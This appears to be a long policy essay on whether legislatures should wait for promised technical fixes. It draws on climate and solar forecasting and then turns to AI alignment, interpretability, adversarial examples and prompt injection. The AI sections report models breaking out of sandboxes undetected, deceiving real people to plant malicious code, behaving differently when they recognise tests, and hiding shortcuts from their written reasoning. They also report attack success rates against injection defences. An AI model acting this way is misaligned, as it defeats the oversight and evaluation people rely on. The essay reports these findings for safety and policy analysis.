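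They had four reasons for preferring the later cuts. Power stations last for decades, and replacing them when they wear out is cheaper than scrapping them early. Clean technology would become cheaper. Money not spent on cuts could earn a return in the meantime. And oceans and plants would have longer to absorb carbon dioxide emitted early.

Richels, Edmonds, Wigley and Howard Gruenspecht quantified the third reason in a chapter of *Climate Change* (Nakićenović, Nordhaus and colleagues, 1996), a volume of workshop papers. At a discount rate of 5% a year, a $100 cut postponed from 1996 to 2020 would cost only $31 in present value. They warned that none of this justified deferring cuts indefinitely, because the total carbon the world could emit was limited. They expected technology to become cheaper only if governments kept up their commitment to research.

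Many readers missed these conditions. Lecocq, Hourcade and Ha Duong (1998) observed that people often took the 1996 paper as a case for doing nothing, despite its authors' warnings. They distinguished between abatement, meaning the emission cuts themselves, and action, which includes whatever makes larger cuts possible later, so a government can postpone abatement without postponing action.

Waiting also led to more warming for decades. In *Stabilization of Atmospheric Greenhouse Gases*, a 1997 technical paper from the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel, the path that reached 550 ppm with later cuts produced more warming and sea level rise until about 2050 than a path that cut emissions earlier but settled at 750 ppm.

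### The reply about inertia

Michael Grubb, an energy economist, answered the case for delay in the same workshop volume. On the late-cutting path to 550 ppm, annual emissions would rise from just under 7 billion tonnes of carbon to about 11 billion over 40 years before falling. The world would therefore have to build much new coal, oil and gas equipment and then replace it with clean equipment. Grubb also doubted that technology would get cheaper while everyone waited, because companies do most of their research to pursue markets.

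Ha-Duong, Grubb and Hourcade (1997), in *Influence of socioeconomic inertia and uncertainty on optimal CO2-emission abatement*, turned the point about equipment into a model. The cost of cutting emissions in a given year is proportional to

x² + D²A²

where x is the share of emissions cut, A is how much that share has grown since the year before, and D is the number of years the energy system takes to change. The first term is the lasting cost of running a cleaner system and the second is the cost of changing over to it.

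Hurrying is expensive because the second term contains the square of A. Suppose a country wants to cut its emissions by 40%. If it takes 40 years, the share of emissions cut grows by one percentage point a year, and if it takes 20 years, by two. Each year of the faster change costs four times as much, but it takes half as many years, so the total cost of changing over doubles (before discounting).

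Most models at the time behaved as if D were about 20 years, roughly the average life of cars, appliances and power stations. Ha-Duong and colleagues thought 40 to 60 years was more realistic, because roads, buildings and cities last longer and because new energy sources had historically taken about 50 years to grow from 1% to half of their potential. They calculated how much more it would cost to meet a ceiling if cuts began in 2020 instead of 1997:

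| Ceiling on carbon dioxide | Extra cost if D is 20 years | Extra cost if D is 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 450 ppm | 25–32% | 70–72% |
| 550 ppm | 2–3% | 8–10% |

If 550 ppm was safe, Wigley and colleagues were nearly right, and a delay of 23 years cost little. But nobody knew in 1997 what level was safe. Ha-Duong and colleagues assumed that the ceiling would be 450, 550 or 650 ppm with equal probability, and that governments would find out which in 2020. The cheapest plan was then to cut emissions by 9–14% by 2020, compared with only 3–7% if a ceiling of 550 ppm was known from the start. The ranges come from discount rates of 3% and 5%. The average ceiling was the same in both cases, but uncertainty justified larger early cuts because switching late to a strict ceiling cost more than cutting too early for a loose one.

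This result does not depend on early cuts making technology cheaper, because the model assumes that technical progress lowers costs by 1% a year whatever governments do. Schwoon and Tol combined inertia with learning by companies as they build clean equipment. They found that this learning had little effect on early cuts and perhaps even reduced them, although it might be expected to strengthen the case for them.

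Events have supported the warning about inertia more than the plan to wait. In Paris in 2015, governments agreed to keep warming well below 2°C, a goal usually associated with a concentration near the 450 ppm ceiling, where delay costs the most. By 2024, carbon dioxide in the air had already passed 420 ppm. Yet Wigley and colleagues were right that clean technology would become much cheaper, and the price of solar power fell faster than almost anyone had forecast.

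### Carbon capture and solar power

Carbon capture and storage (CCS) removes carbon dioxide from the exhaust of a power station or factory and stores it underground. In 2009 the International Energy Agency published a roadmap with a target of 100 large projects by 2020, capturing about 300 million tonnes a year. In 2020 about 26 commercial projects were operating, with a capacity of about 40 million tonnes a year, or 13% of the amount in the roadmap. European leaders had wanted up to 12 demonstration plants by 2015, but the EU's funding programmes did not get any running. Governments and modellers planned around these figures, although they were targets rather than neutral forecasts.

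Oil companies have used carbon capture commercially for about 50 years, injecting the gas to push more oil out of the ground. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, report that carbon capture has not become any cheaper in that time. Engineers knew how to capture carbon dioxide, but where emitting it was free or cheap, a power company had little reason to pay for capturing it.

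Forecasters made the opposite mistake with solar power. Way and colleagues collected 2,905 projections by nine modelling teams of how fast the cost of installing solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projection was 2.6% a year, and all were below 6%. The cost actually fell by 15% a year. At the average projected rate, a system that cost $100 in 2010 would have cost $77 in 2020, but the actual cost was about $20.

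Some of the error arose because many models set a minimum cost for solar power, and the real cost repeatedly fell below it. Without such a limit, a model might replace the world's power stations faster than anyone could build the panels, but Way and colleagues know of no evidence that these minimum costs exist. They also note that the modellers did not intend their projections as forecasts, although governments used them to guide policy.

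A simpler method, Wright's law, did better. It is the observation that a technology's cost tends to fall by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. A 2010 forecast using this rule came much closer to the 2020 cost of solar power than any of the models did. Researchers also tested a version of the rule that estimates the size of its own errors. Using only the data available at past dates, they made about 6,000 forecasts for 50 technologies. For forecasts up to 20 years ahead, the errors were about as large as the method predicted.

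Even a good forecasting method leaves wide margins of error, so a technology with a long record of getting cheaper could still cost as much in ten years as it does now. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) used 33 years of data to forecast that solar panels would go on getting about 10% cheaper each year. The yearly change had varied around that average by about 15 percentage points. If each year's variation is independent of the last, the central forecast is that panels will cost 37% of today's price in ten years, with a 95% chance that the figure will be between 13% and 106%.

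Solar power became cheap after decades of government support, not because people waited for it. The US government bought early panels for satellites and funded research after the 1973 oil crisis. Japan began subsidising rooftop systems in 1994. From 2000 Germany guaranteed solar producers a high price for 20 years, which households paid for through their electricity bills. Chinese manufacturers built huge factories with help from local governments and state banks. *A new perspective on decarbonising the global energy system* (Ives, Righetti and colleagues, 2021) attributes the fall in cost, more than a thousandfold over about 50 years, to the experience companies gained in designing, making, financing and installing panels. Way and colleagues are more cautious about the cause, and treat production as a stand-in for research and other efforts that grow alongside it. On either account, someone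 had to pay for solar power while it was still expensive.

### Promises that replaced each other

Carbon capture may be one example of a longer pattern. *The co-evolution of technological promises, modelling, policies and climate change targets*, by McLaren and Markusson, divides climate policy since about 1990 into five phases, each with its own type of target and expected technology. Around the Rio summit of 1992, when the goal was to stabilise greenhouse gases, the expected technology was nuclear power. After the Kyoto agreement of 1997, it was cleaner fuels, energy efficiency and carbon capture. By the Copenhagen summit of 2009, modellers had begun to rely on burning plant matter for energy and burying the carbon dioxide, which would in theory take carbon out of the air. Later plans added other ways of removing carbon, and McLaren and Markusson expect the next promise to be reflecting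 sunlight away from the Earth.

*A brief history of climate targets and technological promises* (McLaren, 2020) describes a self-reinforcing process. Modellers add a promised technology because it makes a target cheaper to reach. The models minimise discounted cost, so they select carbon capture later over closing coal plants now, and smaller near-term cuts look sufficient. Emissions keep rising, and after some years a technology that was added to save money has become necessary to meet the target, even though hardly anyone has built it. That shortfall makes room for promises of another technology.

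The damage can also be physical. According to McLaren and Markusson, the promise that new power stations would be "CCS-ready" made it easier to keep building fossil fuel plants. A coal plant built on that promise can run for decades without capturing any carbon.

The evidence is a historical narrative, with national examples mostly from Britain. It shows fairly clearly that modellers relied on technologies that then arrived late, on a small scale or not at all. It is weaker evidence that the promises caused the delay. Cutting emissions was expensive and unpopular, so governments might have delayed anyway and found another excuse. Separating these explanations would require comparing governments that relied heavily on a promised technology with similar ones that did not, which McLaren and Markusson do not attempt. They say that the promises may have been made in good faith and that the delay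 may be visible only in hindsight.

Their list of promises also omits solar power, the technology that most exceeded its forecasts. That doesn't refute their account, since the expectation of cheap solar panels was not why governments put off emissions cuts. But a reader who knew only this history would conclude that hopes for clean technology always disappoint.

### Using the record to make a forecast

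These cases vary too widely to give a typical delay that a legislature could add to any promised date. The repository is at least 17 years late and has no new date. Carbon capture had reached about an eighth of its planned capacity by the target date. The cost of solar power fell as much in ten years as the average projection implied it would in sixty.

A missed date is more informative, because it should change the forecast for the years that follow. In the example of the invented law on AI agents that pay bills, suppose a legislator thinks there is a 70% chance that a hijack-proof design is achievable. If it is, it has a 30% chance of arriving each year until it does, and if it isn't, it will never arrive. The chance that it arrives in the first year is therefore 21% (0.7 × 0.3). The chance that three years pass without it is 34% (0.7³) if the design is achievable and 100% if it isn't.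 After three such years, the chance that the design is achievable falls to 44%, and the chance that it arrives in the next year falls to 13%.

The NRC moved the date and kept the assurance instead of revising its confidence like this. A smaller revision is reasonable if the delay had a specific cause that has since ended, such as a year without funding, but the forecaster should be able to name the cause and show that it has ended.

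The forecaster's interests also matter. The NRC had said it would stop licensing reactors if it lost confidence in a repository, so admitting doubt would have disrupted its own work and the industry it regulated. An AI company that predicts a fix in order to postpone a rule has a similar conflict of interest. But disinterested forecasters can also be badly wrong. The solar modellers had no obvious reason to want expensive panels, and all 2,905 of their projections were wrong in the same direction. A legislature would learn more by asking forecasters for the predictions they made five or ten years ago and checking how those turned out.

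The best-tested forecasting methods may not help with a new fix. Way and colleagues point out that most technologies do not get steadily cheaper, and that their method for solar power suits only the minority that do. A technology must be on sale for some years before anyone can tell which group it belongs to. Solar panels and carbon capture both worked before anyone made the forecasts discussed here, so the open question was how much they would cost and how many people would use them. A training method that nobody has yet shown to work has no price history to extend, so its forecast should be less certain than any of these.

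We should also check whether anyone had to deliver the predicted fix. The NRC predicted a repository that it had no power to build. The Department of Energy had a legal duty to collect the fuel, but when it failed, taxpayers paid the damages and the reactors kept running. Nobody bound later governments to make the steep emission cuts that the 1996 plan depended on, although Richels and colleagues had suggested periodic reviews and performance milestones. German solar producers, by contrast, earned the guaranteed price only for electricity they supplied. One successful case can't prove that paying only on delivery works, but a forecast deserves less trust if the people who make it lose nothing when it fails.

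Finally, people remember these cases because their outcomes were dramatic. A repository that opened on schedule would have attracted no court rulings, and few people outside the industry would know its history. Collecting famous failures therefore makes promised fixes look worse than they are, while collecting successes makes them look better. *A brief exploration of S-curves* (Wagenvoort, 2026) finds that energy forecasts have systematically underestimated the technologies most important for replacing fossil fuels. But those technologies are important today partly because they became cheap, and equally promising ones that stayed expensive are no longer counted among them. Even the tests on 50 technologies include only those with cost records.

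To get a fairer sample, researchers could pick a field and a year, list every fix that companies, agencies or scientists then expected by a stated date, and count how many arrived on time, late or never. They would have to compile the list from documents written at the time, because a list made from memory will leave out fixes that worked without attracting attention and those that everyone has forgotten.

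## Forecasting alignment and security fixes for AI

AI developers rarely predict when a safety method will be ready. Two prominent forecasts about alignment are for 2027. The security record is longer, because researchers have been trying to stop one kind of attack since 2013 and a related one since 2022.

### Four years to solve alignment

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "Superalignment" team under Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, and Jan Leike. The team had four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023) reports that OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. Leike called this the largest investment in alignment ever made and said it was probably more than humanity had previously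 spent on the subject.

According to the introduction to the podcast interview *AXRP Episode 24 Superalignment with Jan Leike*, the Superalignment team wanted to build a trustworthy AI researcher about as capable as a human one and have it solve the rest of the alignment problem.

The team lasted ten months. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the group and moved its remaining members elsewhere in the company. Leike complained publicly that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products", and Fortune reported that the team had never received the promised computing power. The four-year deadline of July 2027 has not passed, but in December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, wrote in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that "alignment is not solved".

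This is weak evidence about how hard alignment is, because nobody carried out the plan OpenAI described. It is better evidence about forecasts that depend on a company's budget. Anyone who predicts when researchers will finish is also predicting that their employer will keep supporting them, and OpenAI had no obligation to do so. Funding also ran out for the American nuclear waste repository, even though a law backed the project.

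### Interpretability by 2027

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. Engineers don't write a model's behaviour line by line, so they can see the billions of numbers inside it without knowing why it behaves as it does. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei wrote that Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also bet strongly that within five to ten years it would become a dependable "MRI for AI", a scan that could find, for example, a tendency to lie or to seek power.

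Anthropic's researchers had found over 30 million features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to concepts, in a medium-sized model. Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more, so the researchers had found perhaps 3%. He thought it was too early to require companies to scan their models, since nobody could yet say what such a law should include, and he proposed requiring them to disclose their safety practices instead.

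Amodei also thought that extremely powerful AI could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027. On his own dates, the danger might come three to nine years before the scan. He recognized this and described a race between interpretability and model intelligence, which he hoped governments would influence by restricting chip exports to China. A lobbyist who quoted only the five-to-ten-year bet would omit his forecast of when powerful AI could arrive, which is the part that matters most to a legislature.

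Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly at a full account of a model's mechanisms. On 3 December 2026 it said that it now concentrates more on research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). The full account has proved difficult, while translating a model's internal activity into ordinary text has gone better. Anthropic already runs monitors that use such translation tools, though the team does not think them reliable enough to be a primary safeguard. A year earlier, Google DeepMind's team had described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025).

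*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one of these translation tools. One model describes a snapshot of another model's internal activity in words, and a second model rebuilds the snapshot from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the snapshot. Anthropic used the tool when it examined Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model had recognised a test without saying so. Other methods supported the finding. But training does not directly reward faithful descriptions, so investigators still have to check them.

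"By 2027" could mean the start of the year or the end. Either way, if Anthropic's own team would not make its method the primary defence, the company does not yet have one that reliably detects most problems. The goal could still be met in a different way from the one Amodei described, because an engineer can detect a problem without understanding everything else in the model.

Anthropic has met another dated goal early. In February 2026 it set out to build, by 1 January 2027, an automated method of finding jailbreaks, tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. The method was to match or beat the hundreds of outside people the company rewards for finding jailbreaks, at least for safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company compared the system with bug bounties it ran between April and September, and declared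 the goal met on 6 October.

| Prediction | Deadline | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's team solves the core problems of superintelligence alignment | July 2027 | OpenAI dissolved the team in 2024, and the problem is unsolved |
| Interpretability reliably detects most model problems | 2027 | Monitors are in use but are not a primary defence |
| Interpretability becomes an "MRI for AI" | 2030–2035 | Too early to judge |
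| Automated jailbreak search matches outside testers | 1 January 2027 | Anthropic met the goal in October 2026 |

Four predictions are too few to estimate a success rate, and Anthropic judged the results itself. Unlike the others, the goal it met had a deadline less than a year away, a technical path the researchers already had in mind, and a comparison they had specified beforehand. They still claimed only "moderate confidence". The goal was also narrower than a fix, because finding more jailbreaks helps a company block them but does not itself block any.

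### Altered images

The longest record in AI security concerns adversarial examples, inputs altered so that a model gets them wrong. Christian Szegedy and colleagues drew attention to the problem in December 2013 in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They changed a photograph of a school bus so slightly that a person would see no difference, but a neural network labelled it an ostrich.

The most dependable defence has been to put altered images into the training data with their correct labels. Researchers usually measure progress on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures of things like frogs and lorries, and allow the attacker to change each pixel's brightness by about 3% of the full range. Ordinary models get almost every attacked picture wrong, even though they get nearly every unaltered one right. In 2017 Aleksander Madry and colleagues trained a model that got about 46% of attacked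 pictures right. By 2024 the best published figure was about 75%, from *MeanSparse* by Sajjad Amini and colleagues.

Seven years of steady progress cut the error rate under attack by roughly half, but only on pictures 32 pixels wide and against an attacker who obeys a strict limit. Brian Bartoldson and colleagues estimated in 2024 that more data and computing power would raise accuracy under attack slowly, to a ceiling of about 90%. People also reach only about 90%, partly because some of the altered pictures no longer show what their labels say, so a perfect score on this test would be meaningless.

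Many defences looked effective until someone attacked them properly. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine that a leading conference had just accepted, and defeated six completely and one partly. Two years later Florian Tramèr and colleagues defeated all 13 that they examined. The inventors had already tried attacks tailored to their own defences, but their tests were incomplete, and the critics found stronger attacks. These counts may exaggerate how often defences fail, because critics may choose targets that look weak, but they show that an inventor's own tests are poor evidence that a problem has been fixed.

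### Hidden instructions

Prompt injection is the hijacking of a model through instructions hidden in what it reads. The programmer Simon Willison named it in September 2022. Examples include the assistant that forwards a user's inbox to a stranger and the payment agent in the invoice law. Developers defend against it by training models to ignore commands that don't come from the user, scanning incoming text for suspicious passages, and making the agent ask before it does anything important.

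These measures have lowered the success rate, but attackers can try more than once. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, includes tests by the security company Gray Swan. A single attack worked about 4.7% of the time, but attackers succeeded about 34% of the time when given ten attempts and 63% when given a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one of a hundred would almost always succeed. The attacks still failed in 37% of cases, which suggests that some situations are much safer than others. Models have changed a great deal since, so these rates are out of date, but the gap between one attempt and a hundred is still important to check in any newer result.

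Defences for language models have followed the same pattern as image defences. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The original papers for most of these defences reported attack success rates near zero, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

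OpenAI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) both doubt that prompt injection will ever be completely solved. In December 2025 OpenAI compared it to scams and said it was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The admission is more credible because OpenAI sells agents and has reason to sound more hopeful. The same month, the NCSC gave a technical reason by comparing prompt injection with an older flaw called SQL injection. In that flaw, a website's database runs text that a visitor typed into a form as if it were a command. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately. A language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text, with no boundary between them, so the NCSC warned that there may never be a comparable remedy. It advised assuming that some attacks will succeed and limiting what they can do.

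*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes a system in which a model plans the task using only the user's request. Ordinary software then tracks where each piece of data came from and blocks any action that a written policy forbids. The agent completed 77% of a set of test tasks with provable security, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent. The guarantee extends only as far as the policies do. An invoice with a false account number could still send money to a thief if the policies let the agent take account numbers from invoices. Because the protection makes the agent less useful, a legislature deciding whether to wait for a fix has to consider partly whether companies will accept that loss, as well as when a fix will arrive.

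Someone who still wants a number for a complete fix can start from Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for estimating the chance of something that has not happened yet. After n years of attempts without success, the chance of success within the next m years is

m ÷ (n + m + 1)

For prompt injection, after four years without a fix, the formula gives a 17% chance of one in the next year and 29% in the next two. For adversarial examples, after 13 years, the chances are 7% and 12.5%. The invoice example assumed an arrival rate of 30% a year, or 51% over two years, which now looks high. The formula treats every year of research as equal and uses no information about the problem itself. The NCSC's argument and the resemblance between prompt injection and the older problem of altered images are reasons to lower the estimate, while more or faster research would be a reason to raise it.

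### Lower failure rates

A method that falls well short of a complete solution can still prevent a lot of harm. In November 2026 Anthropic published tests in which a model worked inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to limit what it can reach. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios, while its successor, Mythos 5.2, did so in 3.1%. That is a thirteenfold reduction in a kind of misbehaviour that has already caused real break-ins.

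The drop from 39% to 3.1% looks somewhat larger because it starts from Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested. Claude Opus 5.5 had already scored 3.3% in the sandbox test. A forecaster who extended the line from 39% to 3.1% would be treating an unusually bad model as typical. But two models in a row at about 3% suggest that the low figure was not luck.

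AISI instead measured how well models can escape if they try. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a test in which researchers had models try to leave a simulated sandbox while a monitor checked their actions. A pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards switched off, refused in 64% of runs. When it went ahead in the weakest sandbox, it got out without setting off an alarm 45% of the time, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps. Together, the two sets of tests suggest that this model is much less inclined to leave its sandbox than Mythos 5 was, and better at leaving unnoticed than the earlier models AISI tested. If so, the remaining danger depends more on whether the training keeps working.

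A lower failure rate strengthens the case for deferral because it makes harm less likely during the wait. In the invoice example, a 2% monthly chance of a serious hijacking became a 38% chance over two years. If better training cut the monthly chance to 0.5%, the two-year chance would be 11%. A legislature might reasonably accept that risk for payments, though it would not for pathogens.

Showing that the rule has become unnecessary is harder. If companies run 13 times as many agents on similar work, a thirteenfold improvement leaves the number of incidents unchanged. The result also comes from one developer, while a rule covers all of them. And the next model may be worse, as Mythos 5 was.

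Proving that a failure rate is very low also takes many tests. To be 95% sure that a failure happens less than once in 10,000 tasks, testers need about 30,000 consecutive tasks without a failure (three divided by the target rate). At its 3.1% failure rate, Mythos 5.2 would be expected to fail about 930 times in 30,000 scenarios. Anthropic designed the scenarios to expose bad behaviour, so ordinary use should be safer, but the comparison roughly shows how far a large improvement can be from a safeguard that could replace a legal duty.

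### AI that does the safety research

All of this describes research at human speed. The best reason to expect faster progress is that AI will do much of the work, as the Superalignment team had planned. Anthropic's jailbreak finder already outperforms hundreds of people at one safety task. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave AI agents their translation tool and asked them to investigate a model with a planted fault. These agents did better than agents without the tool, and could succeed even without seeing the data that caused the fault.

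The best evidence on speed is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A team equivalent to two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR would not be surprised by a speedup as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

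The main public measure is an index of benchmark scores, on which progress was 1.9 times as fast as before. Other analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot verify part of the conclusion.

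Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a doubling of progress implies a much bigger boost to researchers. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. If better algorithms and more computing power normally contribute equally to progress in models, and computing power is growing no faster than before, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra allows a range of two to three times. Researchers also need experiments, which use computing power. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, tripling the output of algorithms takes nine times the labour, because output rises with the square root of labour. New ideas also get harder to find, so Cotra roughly estimates that AI is now speeding up Anthropic's researchers about tenfold.

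If safety researchers get the same tenfold help and depend on experiments to the same degree, their output would rise about threefold (the square root of ten), and they would do about six years' worth of research at the old pace in two calendar years. Laplace's rule would then put the chance of a complete fix for prompt injection within two years at 55% instead of 29%. A legislator who relies only on the historical record could therefore be much too pessimistic about a fix.

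That supposition is doubtful because METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, where a computer can check the answer. Searching for jailbreaks is such a task, since an attempt either works or doesn't, but finding out whether a model will remain honest in untested situations is not. This suggests that automation should help some security work sooner than it helps alignment, and a forecast for "safety research" in general hides that difference.

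Nobody outside the companies knows how much of the extra effort goes into safety, either. METR planned to check how Anthropic split its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped this part midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. That split may have been the most useful number in the exercise for someone forecasting a fix.

The main reply is that AI that speeds up safety research also speeds up the danger. If capabilities and safety research both run at double speed, a fix that would have taken four years arrives in two, but so does the model it was meant for, and the order in which they arrive doesn't change. Meanwhile, a two-year deferral allows about four years' worth of capability gains at the old pace, while parliaments and courts work no faster. The case for waiting therefore depends on whether safety gains more from the speedup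 than capability does, which depends on how much danger each unit of safety research removes.

AI capability has recently outpaced at least one forecast. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt, a well-known forecaster, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Cotra says that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That extrapolation relies heavily on one year of benchmark scores, and METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. Even so, a legislature should not assume that technical fixes will arrive sooner than expected while the danger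 does not.

Another problem with letting AI do safety research is that people have to be able to trust it. The Superalignment plan made trustworthiness the first step for this reason. If a model that might be misaligned produces the evidence that its successor is safe, people have to check the evidence themselves, and checking could become the slowest part of the work.

### Knowing that a fix has arrived

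Testing a model's alignment is already hard, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. In one pre-release test, AISI found that Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), OpenAI has reported that its newer models can often recognise tests too, and unrealistic data or tool responses can give a test away.

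Suppose a legislator thinks a new alignment method has a 50% chance of working. If it works, the model always passes a certain test, and if it doesn't, the model passes 20% of the time. A pass then raises the legislator's estimate to 83%. Now suppose that a model on which the method has failed recognises the test 96% of the time, always behaves well when it does, and otherwise still passes 20% of the time. It will pass about 97% of the time overall, so a pass raises the estimate to only 51%.

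That is a worst case, since models that suspect a test do not always behave well. In July 2026, during a hacking test run by AISI, Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code by deceiving real people unconnected to the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the episode in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A failed test can therefore be more informative than a passed one.

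AISI and Anthropic disagree about why newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in this setting. XenoSpectrum describes the two possible explanations as improved training and awareness of being evaluated. It is also unclear which explains the fall from 39% to 3.1%, because Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models. Anthropic says this suspicion makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. Researchers can investigate by suppressing the internal activity associated with suspicion and checking whether behaviour gets worse. When Anthropic tried this on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, misbehaviour rose in some cases.

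Many developers also read the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts, which can reveal a bad plan. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, and anyone counting only those would have thought the penalty had worked. But the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, because the penalty had partly taught it to leave them out of the text. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

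Written reasoning may also become less useful without any such mistake. AISI's researchers gave models mathematics problems without letting them write down their working. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models had managed only six-minute ones. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning on request, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only by explicitly instructing the models, so the result does not show how often models hide things in normal use. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

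Tools that look inside the model could make up for some of this loss, which is one reason Lindsey gives for Anthropic's change of priorities. But these tools are new, and a developer who trained a model to satisfy them might repeat Google's accident, this time with the model's internals. It would be safer to exclude at least one checking method from training, so that it can still detect a model that has only learned to pass the others.

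A government can test a security fix by hiring outside attackers, as long as it tells them how the defence works. It has no equivalent test for an alignment claim if the model misbehaves only when it detects no sign of testing. Incident records from real use would help, but a record with no incidents could mean either that the model behaved well or that nobody noticed its misbehaviour.

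## Calculating how long an expected fix justifies waiting

A legislature with a forecast of the fix must still decide whether to wait for it. Suppose it is considering a law requiring AI developers to keep their model weights in highly secure data centres, while engineers are working on chips that would make stolen weights useless. If the engineers succeed, nobody will need the secure data centres. The legislature wants to know how soon the chips would have to arrive for waiting to be the better choice.

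The test that follows is an original illustration rather than a published result, and its figures are invented. It uses seven quantities.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| K | Sunk cost of adopting the rule | $10 billion |
| c | Cost of keeping the rule for a year | $1 billion |
| h | Hazard rate: the yearly chance of a disaster | Unknown |
| L | Loss if the disaster happens | $10 trillion |
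| e | Share of the expected harm that the rule removes | 0.5 |
| a | Arrival rate of the fix | Varies |
| r | Discount rate | 3% a year |

### Comparing this year with next year

If the country adopts the law a year later, it saves the yearly cost, c. It also keeps K for another year, which is worth rK in interest. And there is a chance, a, that the fix arrives during the year and the country never has to spend K, which is worth aK on average.

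Against these savings, the country goes without protection for a year. The expected harm in that year is hL, and the rule would have removed a share e of it. The country should therefore adopt the rule now if

ehL > c + K(r + a)

Adding up all the years gives the same condition. The rule produces a net benefit of ehL − c each year until the fix arrives. The present value of these benefits is (ehL − c) ÷ (r + a), and the rule is worth having if that exceeds K. The arrival rate, a, is added to the discount rate, r, because later benefits count for less not only through discounting but also because the fix is more likely to have made the rule unnecessary by then.

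The test assumes that the fix ends both the danger and the rule, and that nothing else changes in the meantime. It also relies on an approximation that holds when the hazard is small. If the disaster can happen only once, and would end the need for the rule, the exact condition is

ehL × (r + a) ÷ (r + a + h) > c + K(r + a + (1 − e)h)

When h is much smaller than r + a, the extra terms have little effect. In the results below, they would raise the break-even hazard by at most about 1%.

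If the arrival rate a is constant, it equals one divided by the expected wait, so a fix expected in four years has a rate of 0.25 a year. It still has a 37% chance of taking longer than that. The table shows the yearly hazard at which the data centre law breaks even.

| Expected wait for the fix | Yearly benefit the rule must provide | Break-even hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | $3.8 billion | 0.076%, or 1 in 1,300 |
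| 20 years | $1.8 billion | 0.036%, or 1 in 2,800 |
| It never comes | $1.3 billion | 0.026%, or 1 in 3,800 |

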